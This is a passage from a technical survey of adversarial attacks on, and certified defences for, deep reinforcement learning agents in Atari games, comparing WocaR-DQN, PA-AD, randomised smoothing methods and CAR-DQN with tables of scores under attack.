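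The true worst-case score cannot exceed the clean score, because an attacker can always leave the frames unchanged. A real rise above the clean score proves that the attack is not the strongest possible one. Untargeted PGD does not use the reward, so it may replace a mistaken action with a better one. An agent that scores 30 in Freeway when 34 is possible must be wasting time somewhere, and a forced change of action could by chance save some of it.

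Oikarinen and colleagues give this explanation and take the rises as a sign that PGD is too weak. The mechanism is sound, but chance could explain most of the cases. The Freeway averages each have a standard error of 0.1 to 0.2, about as large as the rise. Chance could also explain the rise in CoinRun, a platform game outside Atari, where the score of an agent trained with RADIAL went from 7.12 to 7.34 at 5/255, with standard errors of 0.14.

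### WocaR-DQN: learning the worst-case value

SA-DQN and RADIAL both try to prevent perturbations from changing the agent's action on each frame considered separately. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* argues that this leaves out the agent's route through the game. For example, two routes home may both be safe without an attack, but one passes right beside a bomb. Under attack, one wrong step on that route is fatal, while a wrong step on the other causes only a short delay. An agent can reduce its risk by choosing the safer route, even if its network is no harder to fool.

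To learn which situations are risky, Liang and colleagues train a second value function, the worst-attack critic. It estimates the total reward of an action on the assumption that an attacker interferes at every later step. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, its target is

$$\underline{y}=r+\gamma\min_{a'\in\Gamma(s')}\underline{Q}^{\text{wc}}(s',a').$$

The critic's update takes the minimum over the actions that the bounds cannot rule out at $s'$, whereas an ordinary DQN takes the maximum over all actions. Liang and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges to the exact worst-case value if the actions considered are exactly those an attacker can trigger. Interval bounds may include extra actions, in which case the update converges to a lower limit on that value. In practice the critic is a neural network trained on samples, so its output is an estimate with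 no guarantee.

GWC uses a similar list, but computing its score requires playing the game, and it ranks actions by Q-values that don't account for attacks. The critic learns from play stored in the agent's memory, and its values account for later attacks. It can therefore guide training without a pre-trained attacker.

WocaR-DQN (worst-case-aware robust DQN) has three value networks. One learns ordinary Q-values and one is the critic. The third, the robust network, plays the game and learns from a mixture of the other two:

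$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[(1-\kappa)\,Q(s',a')+\kappa\,\underline{Q}^{\text{wc}}(s',a')\big]$$

The weight $\kappa$ stays at 0 for the first 2 million steps and then grows to 0.5 over the next 4 million. (The paper's pseudocode attaches the two weights the other way round, but its description of $\kappa$ only makes sense in this order.)

The robust network is also trained with SA-DQN's penalty, weighted by the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current state. In Pong this weight is large when the ball is near the agent's paddle and small when the choice of action hardly matters. Lin and colleagues had used nearly the same quantity in 2017 to decide when to attack. Training took about 18 hours, roughly as long as training with RADIAL.

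### WocaR-DQN's results and a later retest

Liang and colleagues tested three defences with three attacks. They computed MinBest with a single FGSM step and trained each PA-AD attacker for 5 million frames. Because results vary between training runs, they reported results for an agent of middling performance out of 30.

| Game | Agent | Clean | PGD 1/255 | PGD 3/255 | MinBest 1/255 | MinBest 3/255 | PA-AD 1/255 | PA-AD 3/255 |
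|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 13.2 |
| | WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 19.7 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.2 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 9.5 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.1 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 18.5 | 10.8 |
| | WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 29.6 | 19.8 | 24.9 | 12.3 |
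| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,148 | 1,024 | 1,054 | 489 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,178 | 1,176 | 1,049 | 928 | 1,035 | 508 |
| | WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,192 | 1,045 | 1,096 | 754 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 44,638 | 43,970 | 20,678 | 39,736 | 4,214 | 38,432 | 5,516 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,675 | 44,605 | 38,576 | 38,060 | 8,476 | 36,310 | 1,290 |
| | WocaR-DQN | 44,156 | 44,079 | 38,720 | 40,758 | 10,545 | 38,954 | 8,239 |

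WocaR-DQN and RADIAL score nearly the same under PGD, but WocaR-DQN scores higher in every game under the other two attacks. The widest gap is in RoadRunner at a budget of 3/255 (three grey levels), where RADIAL scores 1,290 under PA-AD and WocaR-DQN scores 8,239. WocaR-DQN's score there is still 81% lower than its clean score.

The strongest attack varies between agents. In RoadRunner at a budget of 3/255, MinBest lowers SA-DQN's score more than PA-AD does, but PA-AD does far more damage to RADIAL. An agent's lowest score over several attacks is therefore a better measure of its robustness than its score under any one of them.

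*Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises SA-DQN and RADIAL on similar grounds, arguing that their penalties make successful attacks rarer but that the attacks that do succeed are still damaging. The criticism is less fair to RADIAL, which gives more weight to mistakes that lose more reward. But RADIAL estimates that loss from ordinary Q-values, which don't account for attacks after the current step.

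Some of the figures for the older defences are hard to reconcile with earlier work. Both Zhang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues had certified every tested frame for SA-DQN in Freeway at 1/255, so no attack within that budget could have changed its score in those episodes. Liang and colleagues nevertheless report a drop from 30.0 to 20.1 under PA-AD. They must have attacked a different agent or used a different set-up. Li and colleagues note that the official WocaR-DQN code prepares the game with different software from the other two defences, and for this reason they trained WocaR-DQN again themselves. The two papers' results for RoadRunner at 3/255 differ widely:

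| Agent | PGD, Liang and colleagues | PGD, Li and colleagues | MinBest, Liang and colleagues | MinBest, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 20,678 | 20,910 | 4,214 | 25,548 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 38,576 | 42,162 | 8,476 | 42,036 |
| WocaR-DQN | 38,720 | 19,386 | 10,545 | 21,068 |

The two groups report similar PGD scores for SA-DQN and RADIAL, but the retrained WocaR-DQN gets half of its published score, well below RADIAL's. Their MinBest scores differ by up to a factor of six, so they probably implemented that attack differently.

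WocaR-DQN did better in other parts of the retest. Under MinBest at 5/255, it scored 20.9 in Pong and 1,041 in BankHeist, compared with 4.9 and 733 for RADIAL. Its advantage in these two games seems real, but its lead in RoadRunner may depend on the original set-up. Li and colleagues did not run PA-AD, a learned attacker, on the Atari agents, so their retest does not show whether WocaR-DQN's largest advantage, which was under that attacker, would hold in the common set-up.

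## Learned attacks and guaranteed scores, 2021–2026

An agent's worst-case score is the lowest average that any permitted attack can force. PGD is only one of those attacks, so the score under PGD can only be equal to that minimum or above it. A proof works from the other side:

$$\text{guaranteed score}\ \le\ \text{worst-case score}\ \le\ \text{score under PGD}$$

A stronger attack lowers the figure on the right, and a tighter proof raises the figure on the left. When the two figures are equal, the worst case is known. This happens in Pong at a perturbation size of 1/255, where SA-DQN wins every point under PGD and is proven robust on every frame tested. In RoadRunner, the two figures are far apart.

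### An attacker that learns from the score

Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the strongest attacker is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Their 2021 paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turned that proof into a working attack. The attacker is a neural network that receives the true observation and outputs a change to every number in it. The program then limits the changes to the budget. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker. The attack doesn't require the agent's weights, because it treats the agent as part of the game.

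They also show that an agent can be fragile even if it doesn't use a neural network. In a small grid with one goal and several traps, an agent with an exact table of the best moves always reaches the goal. If an attacker can shift the agent's apparent position by one cell, the strongest attacker repeatedly leads it into a trap, because the table was computed for an agent that knows its true position.

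They suspect that the network is the main weakness in Atari games, and they tested the attack only on simulated robots. The learned attack made two of these robots run backwards, whereas the strongest earlier attack had made them stop.

### PA-AD: choose the action, then find the frame

A DQN with four stacked frames receives 28,224 numbers, and an attacker that must choose a change to each of them has a very hard learning problem. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, proposed PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), which splits the task in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, picks the action $\hat a$ to force on the agent. An "actor", which needs no training, then searches the permitted frames for one that produces it:

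$$\hat s=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\Big(\pi(\hat a|\hat s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a|\hat s)\Big)$$

Here $\pi(a|\hat s)$ is the agent's Q-values converted to probabilities. The director has at most 18 options to choose from.

For a value-based agent, this split does not weaken the attack in principle. The frame affects the game only through the agent's action, so the attack depends only on which actions the permitted frames can trigger. If a permitted frame can trigger $\hat a$, the maximisation finds one. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director therefore gives the strongest possible attack. In practice, the actor's gradient search can miss frames and the director may learn a suboptimal strategy, so an agent's score under PA-AD is only an upper limit on its worst-case score.

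They compared PA-AD with simpler attacks on standard DQNs in seven games, using 1,000 episodes per score. MinBest makes the agent less likely to choose its preferred action, while MinQ steers it towards the action with the lowest Q-value. "Learned, by pixel" is the 2021 attack described above. The table covers the three of these games that are also in the four-game test.

| Game | Budget (grey levels) | Clean | Random noise | MinBest | MinQ | Learned, by pixel | PA-AD |
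|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.05 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.08 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.13 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |

A perturbation of about a twentieth of a grey level is enough to make an agent lose every point in Pong. At the usual budget of 1/255, which is one full grey level, plain PGD already reduces an undefended DQN's score to zero or near it in most of the games, so tests on undefended agents at that budget can't establish which attack is stronger. Differences appear at smaller budgets, where the order of the simple attacks depends on the game. MinQ does less harm than MinBest in Pong but more in RoadRunner. The pixel-level attacker learned almost nothing in the same number of training steps as PA-AD.

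Sun and colleagues attribute part of this fragility to how DQNs learn. Training an image classifier pushes the correct label's score well above the others, whereas minimizing the Bellman error makes value estimates more accurate without widening the gap between the values of two good actions.

### Learned attacks on defended agents

SA-DQN and RADIAL agents are much harder to attack, so Sun and colleagues gave every attack method 30 steps of PGD against them, with each step a tenth of the perturbation budget. PGD is a search method and MinBest is an objective. The attack that the SA-DQN and RADIAL papers call "PGD" has MinBest's objective, so where a later paper lists PGD and MinBest in separate columns, they differ in the details of the search. The scores below are averages over 50 episodes.

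| Agent | Game | Budget | Clean | Random noise | MinBest | MinBest with momentum | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | RoadRunner | 1/255 | 46,440 | 45,032 | 40,422 | 43,856 | 38,652 |
| SA-DQN | BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,237 | 1,236 | 1,235 | 1,233 | 1,237 |
| RADIAL-DQN | RoadRunner | 3/255 | 39,102 | 23,766 | 9,808 | 35,598 | 1,366 |
| RADIAL-DQN | BankHeist | 3/255 | 1,060 | 1,011 | 801 | 460 | 397 |
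| RADIAL-A3C | RoadRunner | 3/255 | 30,854 | 30,690 | 30,198 | 29,936 | 29,768 |
| RADIAL-A3C | BankHeist | 3/255 | 847 | 848 | 644 | 822 | 620 |

In the third row, two attacks did less harm than random noise. Random noise, which moves every pixel up or down by the full budget, cut RADIAL-DQN's RoadRunner score to 23,766. MinBest with momentum, a more elaborate gradient search, left it at 35,598, and MinQ left it at 39,866. Random noise is itself a permitted perturbation, so an attack that does less harm has failed to find the most harmful perturbation allowed. Running random noise at the same budget takes almost no computation and would catch this kind of failure.

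Which agent scores higher also depends on the attack. In RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN scores about 8,000 points more than RADIAL-A3C on clean frames but about 28,000 fewer under PA-AD.

SA-DQN's BankHeist score does not change under any of the attacks tested here, which is consistent with the proof that covers over 98% of its frames. Liang and colleagues later reported that the score dropped to 1,054 under PA-AD at the same budget. This is another of their figures for older defences that is hard to reconcile with earlier work. The RADIAL-DQN agents here have lower clean scores than those in Oikarinen and colleagues' 2021 tables, so they were probably an earlier version. This difference may explain why Li and colleagues found MinBest nearly harmless to RADIAL in RoadRunner.

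Sun and colleagues point out that SA-DQN's version of the games is simpler than the traditional one. It uses a single frame and gives the agent only six actions (four in Pong) instead of 18 (six in Pong). Fewer actions leave an attacker fewer bad moves to force.

In their experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained against a learned attacker did better against that attacker than against a different one. An agent trained against the pixel-level attacker scored 1,772 under that attack and 1,232 under PA-AD. An agent trained against PA-AD scored 2,521 under PA-AD and 1,529 under the pixel-level attack. A fair test therefore has to include an attacker the agent did not train against. PA-AD is also not always the strongest attack. On HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, the pixel-level attack lowered an undefended agent's score to −660, while PA-AD lowered it only to −356.

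A learned attack takes a lot of compute because a separate attacker must be trained for each agent and each attack budget. Sun and colleagues trained each attacker for 5 million frames, compared with 6 million for the DQN it attacked.

### An attacker with a memory

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* introduces AAT, a transformer that takes in recent frames, the agent's actions and its own earlier perturbations, and outputs the next perturbation in a single pass without a gradient search. It learns from recorded attacks, which can include weak ones such as FGSM, and gives more weight to perturbations that reduced later rewards more than expected. Across experiments on six Atari games, robot control tasks and a football simulator, AAT did about 3% better than earlier attacks that learn from reward.

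In theory, the strongest attacker against a fixed agent that reacts only to its current input doesn't need a memory. The attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so the current state contains everything relevant. If memory helps, earlier learned attackers either fell short of the optimum or could not see the full state. A gain of 3% is small compared with the gap between PA-AD and MinBest. It may mean learned attacks are levelling off, but it can't show how far they still are from the worst case.

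AAT limits the ℓ2 length of each perturbation, not the change to each pixel, so its results are not comparable with scores at a per-pixel limit of 1/255. The same is true of nearly all the guarantees below.

### Guarantees from random noise

A guarantee has to hold even against attacks that nobody has tried. Interval bounds provide one, but it can be very loose, as it is for SA-DQN in RoadRunner. Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee without analysing the network. It makes many copies of the frame, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and takes the action that the network chooses for the most copies.

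An attack moves the centre of this cloud of noisy copies. If it moves the centre only a short way compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the votes cannot change much, whatever the network computes. An action with vote share $p$ at the true frame keeps at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

of the votes at any frame within ℓ2 distance $r$. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The chosen action is therefore safe up to a certified radius

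$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the two leading actions. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, use this formula for their agent S-DQN.

Suppose the noise has $\sigma=0.05$, or about 13 grey levels, and the top two actions have vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)\approx-1.28$, the radius is $0.025\times2.56\approx0.064$. At that distance, the leading action's guaranteed share has fallen to one half.

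Now change all 7,056 pixels of a frame by 1/255. The ℓ2 length of this change is

$$\sqrt{7056}\times\frac{1}{255}=\frac{84}{255}\approx0.33,$$

about five times the certified radius. The certificate says nothing about such a frame. Spread evenly, a length of 0.064 allows each pixel to change by only a fifth of a grey level. Concentrated on one pixel, it allows a change of 16 grey levels, which a 1/255 budget forbids. The certificate and the standard test cover different sets of frames, and neither set contains the other. The general relation for $d$ pixels is

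$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty,$$

so a radius $R$ covers per-pixel budgets up to $R/84$ for a single frame and $R/168$ for a stack of four.

More noise gives a larger radius, but the agent then has to act on noisier observations. Sampling also limits the radius, because the vote shares are only estimates. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies agree on an action, the true share is only known to be at least 0.9997 at 95% confidence, so the radius can be at most about 3.4 times $\sigma$. Covering a 1/255 change on every pixel would require a $\sigma$ of about 0.096, or 24 grey levels. Noise of about that size was enough to make Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's Pong agents fail.

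### CROP: certified actions in Pong and Freeway

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied smoothing to agents from eight training methods, including SA-DQN and RADIAL, in Pong and Freeway. It averages the Q-values over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. It then uses the lowest and highest Q-values seen in sampled play to rescale the averages to between 0 and 1, and substitutes them for $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the formula.

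This gives small radii because good actions tend to have similar values. If the two best actions have rescaled values of 0.60 and 0.56, the radius at $\sigma=0.05$ is about 0.0026, even if the network prefers the same action on every noisy copy. The radius was 25 times larger with votes of 0.9 and 0.1. S-DQN counts votes partly to get larger radii and partly to avoid estimating the range of Q-values.

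In Freeway, CROP still certified large radii over 500 decisions, reaching 1.6 for RADIAL at $\sigma=1$ and more than 2.0 for SA-DQN at $\sigma=4$. On an 84 by 84 frame, a radius of 1.6 allows a change of nearly five grey levels on every pixel, well beyond the 1/255 test. But noise with $\sigma=1$ is as large as the full range from black to white, so almost none of the traffic is visible in a single noisy copy of the frame. These agents still scored as well as before with noise up to $\sigma=4$. Averaging over 10,000 copies may recover some of the picture, but the result may also reflect how well an agent can play Freeway without seeing the cars.

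Pong tolerates much less noise, and Wu and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ of 0.01 to 0.03 for it. With their 10,000 samples and the margin they allow for sampling error, the radius cannot exceed about 2.25 times $\sigma$, or less than 0.07. That is a fifth of the radius required for the 1/255 test.

In Pong, the certified radius is low while the ball moves towards the opponent, rises as the ball comes back, and drops sharply once the point is over. The agent is hardest to confuse on the frames that decide the point, which an average radius or a share of certified frames does not show.

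CROP can also certify a score. Like Oikarinen and colleagues' absolute worst-case reward, it plays out every action that the radii do not rule out and keeps the lowest total. Wu and colleagues did this for the first 200 decisions, about 13 seconds of play. In Freeway, the search guaranteed that RADIAL would score at least two points with perturbations of length up to 1.2 on every frame. In Pong, the guaranteed score was above zero only for small perturbations and little noise.

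The search can take exponentially long, and Wu and colleagues advise against it for long games or games with many actions, which seems to exclude BankHeist and RoadRunner. The guarantee is also statistical. Each state where the attacker could interfere carries its own 5% risk of error, so the overall confidence with $N$ such states is $0.95^N$, which falls below one half at 14 states. Speed is also an obstacle, because 10,000 passes through the network took between two and nine seconds and the game needs 15 decisions per second.

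### Certifying the total score

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total score without certifying any action. The agent adds noise once to each frame and plays at normal speed. If it reaches a given score with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, it reaches that score under attack with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

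where $B$ is the combined ℓ2 length of all the perturbations in the episode. The attacker may spread $B$ over the episode or spend it on a few decisive frames, as the timed attacks of 2017 did.

The formula looks like the one for a single frame, but it needed a new proof because ordinary smoothing assumes that the attacker fixes the perturbation before the noise is added. In a game, the attacker sees how earlier noise affected the play and can adjust. Kumar and colleagues prove that this does not weaken the guarantee. The worst case over all games and agents is an attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget on one pixel of the first frame.

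The guaranteed win rate falls quickly as $B$ grows. If an agent wins 90% of its Pong rounds under noise with $\sigma=0.05$, it is guaranteed to win at least 61% with $B=0.05$, 24% with $B=0.10$, and 4% with $B=0.15$. Changing every pixel of one frame by 1/255 requires $B=0.33$, and doing so throughout a round of 100 decisions requires $B=0.33\times\sqrt{100}=3.3$. To guarantee a 50% win rate against that attack, an agent would have to win 99% of its rounds under noise with $\sigma=1.4$.

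Kumar and colleagues tested smoothed agents on versions of Pong that end after one point and Freeway that end after 250 steps. In Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed score was higher than an undefended agent's score under a real attack, so the guarantee has some practical value there, but this was not true in Freeway. In full-length Pong, they found that the certificates do not scale with the length of the game, because the total size of an attack with constant strength in each frame grows with the square root of the number of frames, while the noise an agent can tolerate stays the same.

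*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average total reward by solving an optimisation problem, rather than building the bound from the probabilities of reaching each score. Its method, ReCePS, also handles other limits on the perturbation, such as the number of values changed.

CAMP instead trains the agent to be easier to certify, whereas earlier smoothed agents simply trained with noise. Wang and colleagues add a loss that enlarges a stand-in for the certified radius at each step. Because this loss can distort the Q-values, the playing network imitates a separate Q-network, much as in RS-DQN. CAMP's guaranteed average score is up to twice that of earlier methods. The attack budget again covers the whole episode. With 26 grey levels of noise, the larger of CAMP's two settings, an agent with a 90% chance of reaching some score would be guaranteed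 only a 2% chance if every pixel in a single frame changed by one grey level (1/255).

An average can hide a risk of disaster. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend ReCePS to a measure that penalises uneven results:

$$U=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta X}\big],\qquad\beta<0$$

Here $X$ is the total reward. With $\beta=-0.1$, an agent that scores 20 or 0 with equal chance gets a value of 5.7, while one that always scores 10 gets 10. In OpenAI Gym tasks and a machine-replacement problem, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guarantees, especially at large budgets, but too much risk avoidance lowered the guarantees again. The paper is presented as the first effort to raise such guarantees rather than only compute them, although CAMP had done so a year earlier. The paper's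 theory covers every ℓp norm except ℓ∞, the one used in the four-game test.

The last column of the table shows the norm that a 1/255 attack on single 84 by 84 frames would have over the stretch of play that each radius covers.

| Method | What it certifies | Atari games | ℓ2 radius | Length of a 1/255 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-DQN | each action | Pong, Freeway, RoadRunner | 0.064 in the example above | 0.33 |
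| CROP | each action; lowest score over 200 decisions | Pong, Freeway | 1.6 to over 2 in Freeway; under 0.07 in Pong | 0.33 |
| Policy smoothing | chance of reaching a score; average score | one-round Pong, 250-step Freeway | 1.28σ takes a 90% chance to 50% | 3.3 in Pong, 5.2 in Freeway |
| CAMP | average score | one-round Pong, Freeway, BankHeist | same formula, so 0.064 or 0.13 | 3.3 in Pong |

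### Attacks that leave out the noise

Kumar and colleagues also attacked their smoothed agents and found them far more robust than guaranteed. They could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak. *Breaking the Barrier* suggests that weak attacks explain much of the gap, at least for DQNs.

Sun, Gao and Weng found that earlier smoothed agents scored poorly even without an attack, because the added noise harms a DQN's play. Their agent, S-DQN, therefore passes each noisy frame through a second network that removes most of the noise before the Q-network sees it. S-DQN seemed very robust to ordinary PGD, but that attack computes its gradient on a frame without noise, which S-DQN's networks never receive. Their corrected attack adds the noise before computing the gradient. The table compares the two attacks at a budget of 0.05 per pixel, nearly 13 grey levels.

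| Game | Clean | PGD | PGD with noise | PA-AD | PA-AD with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Freeway, S-DQN keeps 94% of its clean score under the ordinary PGD attack but 19% under a corrected version that accounts for the noise S-DQN adds to observations. Accounting for this noise matters more here than learning the attack. PA-AD, which is learned, was much stronger than PGD when both ignored the noise, but PGD did more harm in Freeway when both accounted for it. In Pong, S-DQN lost only about two points under any of the four attacks, at a budget of 0.05 per pixel, more than twice the largest in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. No certificate supports that Pong score, because a change of 0.05 on every pixel has an ℓ2 length of 4.2, which is too large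 to certify.

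## Whether robustness has to cost score, 2020–2026

Defences often lower an agent's clean score. For example, SA-DQN scores 30 in Freeway, compared with 34 for a standard DQN. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues proved that a conflict between robustness and score can be unavoidable. Li and colleagues replied in 2024, and at greater length in February 2025, that the conflict almost never arises in practice. Their disagreement depends on whether an altered frame could be mistaken for a different situation in the game.

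### A three-state game with no best robust policy

Zhang and colleagues' example has three states and two actions. Action 2 earns a point in state 1, action 1 earns a point in states 2 and 3, and the other choices earn nothing. The ordinary optimal policy earns a point at every step, so its value is 100 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Now an adversary shows the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. The optimal policy picks the wrong action every time, so its value falls to 0. An agent that picks actions at random is right half the time whatever it sees, so its value is 50 with or without the adversary.

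Robustness lowers the agent's clean value in this game. To earn anything from state 1 under attack, the agent must sometimes take action 2 when it observes state 2. That action is a mistake when the observation is correct, so the agent's clean value in state 2 must be below 100.

Also, no policy is best in every state. Suppose correct play in states 2 and 3 keeps the agent moving between them. A policy of always taking action 1 then has a value of 100 from either state under any attack, but 0 from state 1. Any policy that does better from state 1 does worse from states 2 and 3.

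Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under attack, a randomised policy can outperform every deterministic one, which cannot happen in an ordinary Markov decision process. A DQN's policy is deterministic, so it cannot use this defence.

The proof shows that such games exist, but it doesn't show that Pong is one of them. The adversary in the example can swap one state's observation for another's, and changing each pixel by one grey level can't do that.

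### If the best action stays the same

Li and colleagues start from this difference. Let $Q^*$ be the true Q-values under optimal play. They define the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state as the permitted frames that have the same best action:

$$B^*(s)=\big\{\hat s\in B(s):\ \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\big\}$$

They then assume that the adversary can only choose frames from $B^*(s)$. An agent that follows $Q^*$ takes the same action on all of these frames, so no attack lowers its value. No other policy has a higher value on clean frames, and no policy does better under its worst-case attack than on clean frames, so the ordinary optimal policy is also the best one under attack.

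The proof is short because most of the result follows from the assumption. To justify the assumption, Li and colleagues show that $B^*(s)$ differs from $B(s)$ only within a distance $\varepsilon$ of states where two actions tie for best or where $Q^*$ jumps in a way that changes the best action. They argue that both kinds of state are rare in complex games. They also include example frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner in which the attack does not move the ball, the cars or the trucks.

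### Why ordinary training still gives a fragile agent

Standard DQNs train towards the ordinary optimum but fail under perturbations of one grey level, which is puzzling if that optimum is robust. Li and colleagues argue that a network only approximates $Q^*$, and that the usual measure of its error permits mistakes that leave it vulnerable to such perturbations.

Ordinary training reduces an average error, which corresponds to the 1-norm. This average can be tiny even if the network is badly wrong in many narrow places. For example, if states lie on a line from 0 to 1, there could be a faulty sliver 0.00001 wide after every 0.01. The slivers would cover a thousandth of the line, so an agent would rarely meet one on clean frames. But no state would be more than 0.005 from a sliver, so an attacker who can shift the state by that much could always reach one.

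The infinity norm measures the largest error anywhere, so a small value rules out even narrow regions of large error. Li and colleagues construct a game in which, for every other norm, a value function can be arbitrarily close to $Q^*$ and still be open to attack in almost every state. If the infinity-norm error is small, only states near a point where the best action changes are vulnerable. This proves that a value function with small average error can be fragile, but not that average error makes real Atari networks fragile.

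Nobody knows $Q^*$ for an Atari game, so training has to use the Bellman error instead, the gap between $Q$ and its own target $\mathcal{T}Q$. In the infinity norm, a small Bellman error does guarantee a small distance from $Q^*$:

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\|\mathcal{T}Q-Q\|_\infty$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 100. Preserving a lead of 0.04 between two actions requires each value to be accurate to within 0.02, which in turn requires a Bellman error below 0.0002 on every frame. The theory supports training the network to reduce this error, but a real network is unlikely to reduce it enough for the guarantee to apply.

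### The CAR-DQN loss

Li and colleagues' agent is called CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN). Ideally its loss would compare the network's value on each perturbed frame with the target for that frame. But the game always continues from the true state, so there is no recorded reward or next frame for the perturbed one. CAR-DQN uses the clean frame's target instead. For a recorded step $i$, the error is

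$$\delta_i=\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\Big|\,r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_i,a';\theta^-)-Q(\hat s,a_i;\theta)\Big|.$$

CAR-DQN trains the value of the recorded action towards the same target for every version of a frame that the noise limit permits. Unlike SA-DQN and RADIAL, it has no penalty that favours the agent's current choice.

The infinity norm would then keep only the largest error in each training batch, which wastes the other samples. CAR-DQN instead uses a weighted sum:

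$$L=\sum_i\alpha_i\delta_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{\delta_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\delta_j/\lambda}}$$

With $\lambda=1$, the value used in the main tests, errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1 get weights of about 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards 0, only the largest error counts, and as $\lambda$ grows, the loss approaches a plain average.

Li and colleagues compared these settings with agents trained on the ordinary 1-norm and 2-norm Bellman errors. Each cell shows the clean score followed by the score under PGD at 1/255.

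| Training error | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 21.0 / −21.0 | 33.9 / 0.0 | 1,326 / 27 | 43,795 / 0 |
| 2-norm | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 1,315 / 19 | 30,620 / 0 |
| CAR-DQN, λ = 1 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 1,356 / 1,357 | 49,500 / 48,230 |
| CAR-DQN, largest error only | 21.0 / 21.0 | 31.6 / 31.5 | 1,308 / 1,289 | 25,160 / 24,540 |
| CAR-DQN, plain average | 20.6 / 20.7 | 31.5 / 30.9 | 1,326 / 1,316 | 40,890 / 36,760 |

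They take the first three rows as confirmation that the infinity norm is necessary, but the last row complicates this. The method in the last row averages over the batch, as the 1-norm does, and still keeps about 90% of its clean score in RoadRunner and nearly all of it in the other three games. It differs from the method in the first row by searching for the worst perturbed frame. That search is part of the infinity norm, since a maximum over all frames includes the perturbed ones, but giving extra weight to the worst samples in a batch seems to matter much less. In RoadRunner, keeping only the largest error cut the clean score by half.

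### CAR-DQN's scores at three budgets

All the defended agents below trained with a budget of 1/255 and used bounds on the network's output during training. Each score is an average over 50 episodes. CAR-DQN started from Zhang and colleagues' standard DQN and trained for another 4.5 million steps, which took about 14 hours.

| Game | Agent | Clean | MinBest 1/255 | PGD 1/255 | MinBest 3/255 | PGD 3/255 | MinBest 5/255 | PGD 5/255 |
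|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −9.5 | −19.6 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 4.9 | 21.0 |
| | WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| | CAR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.2 | 29.2 | 27.7 |
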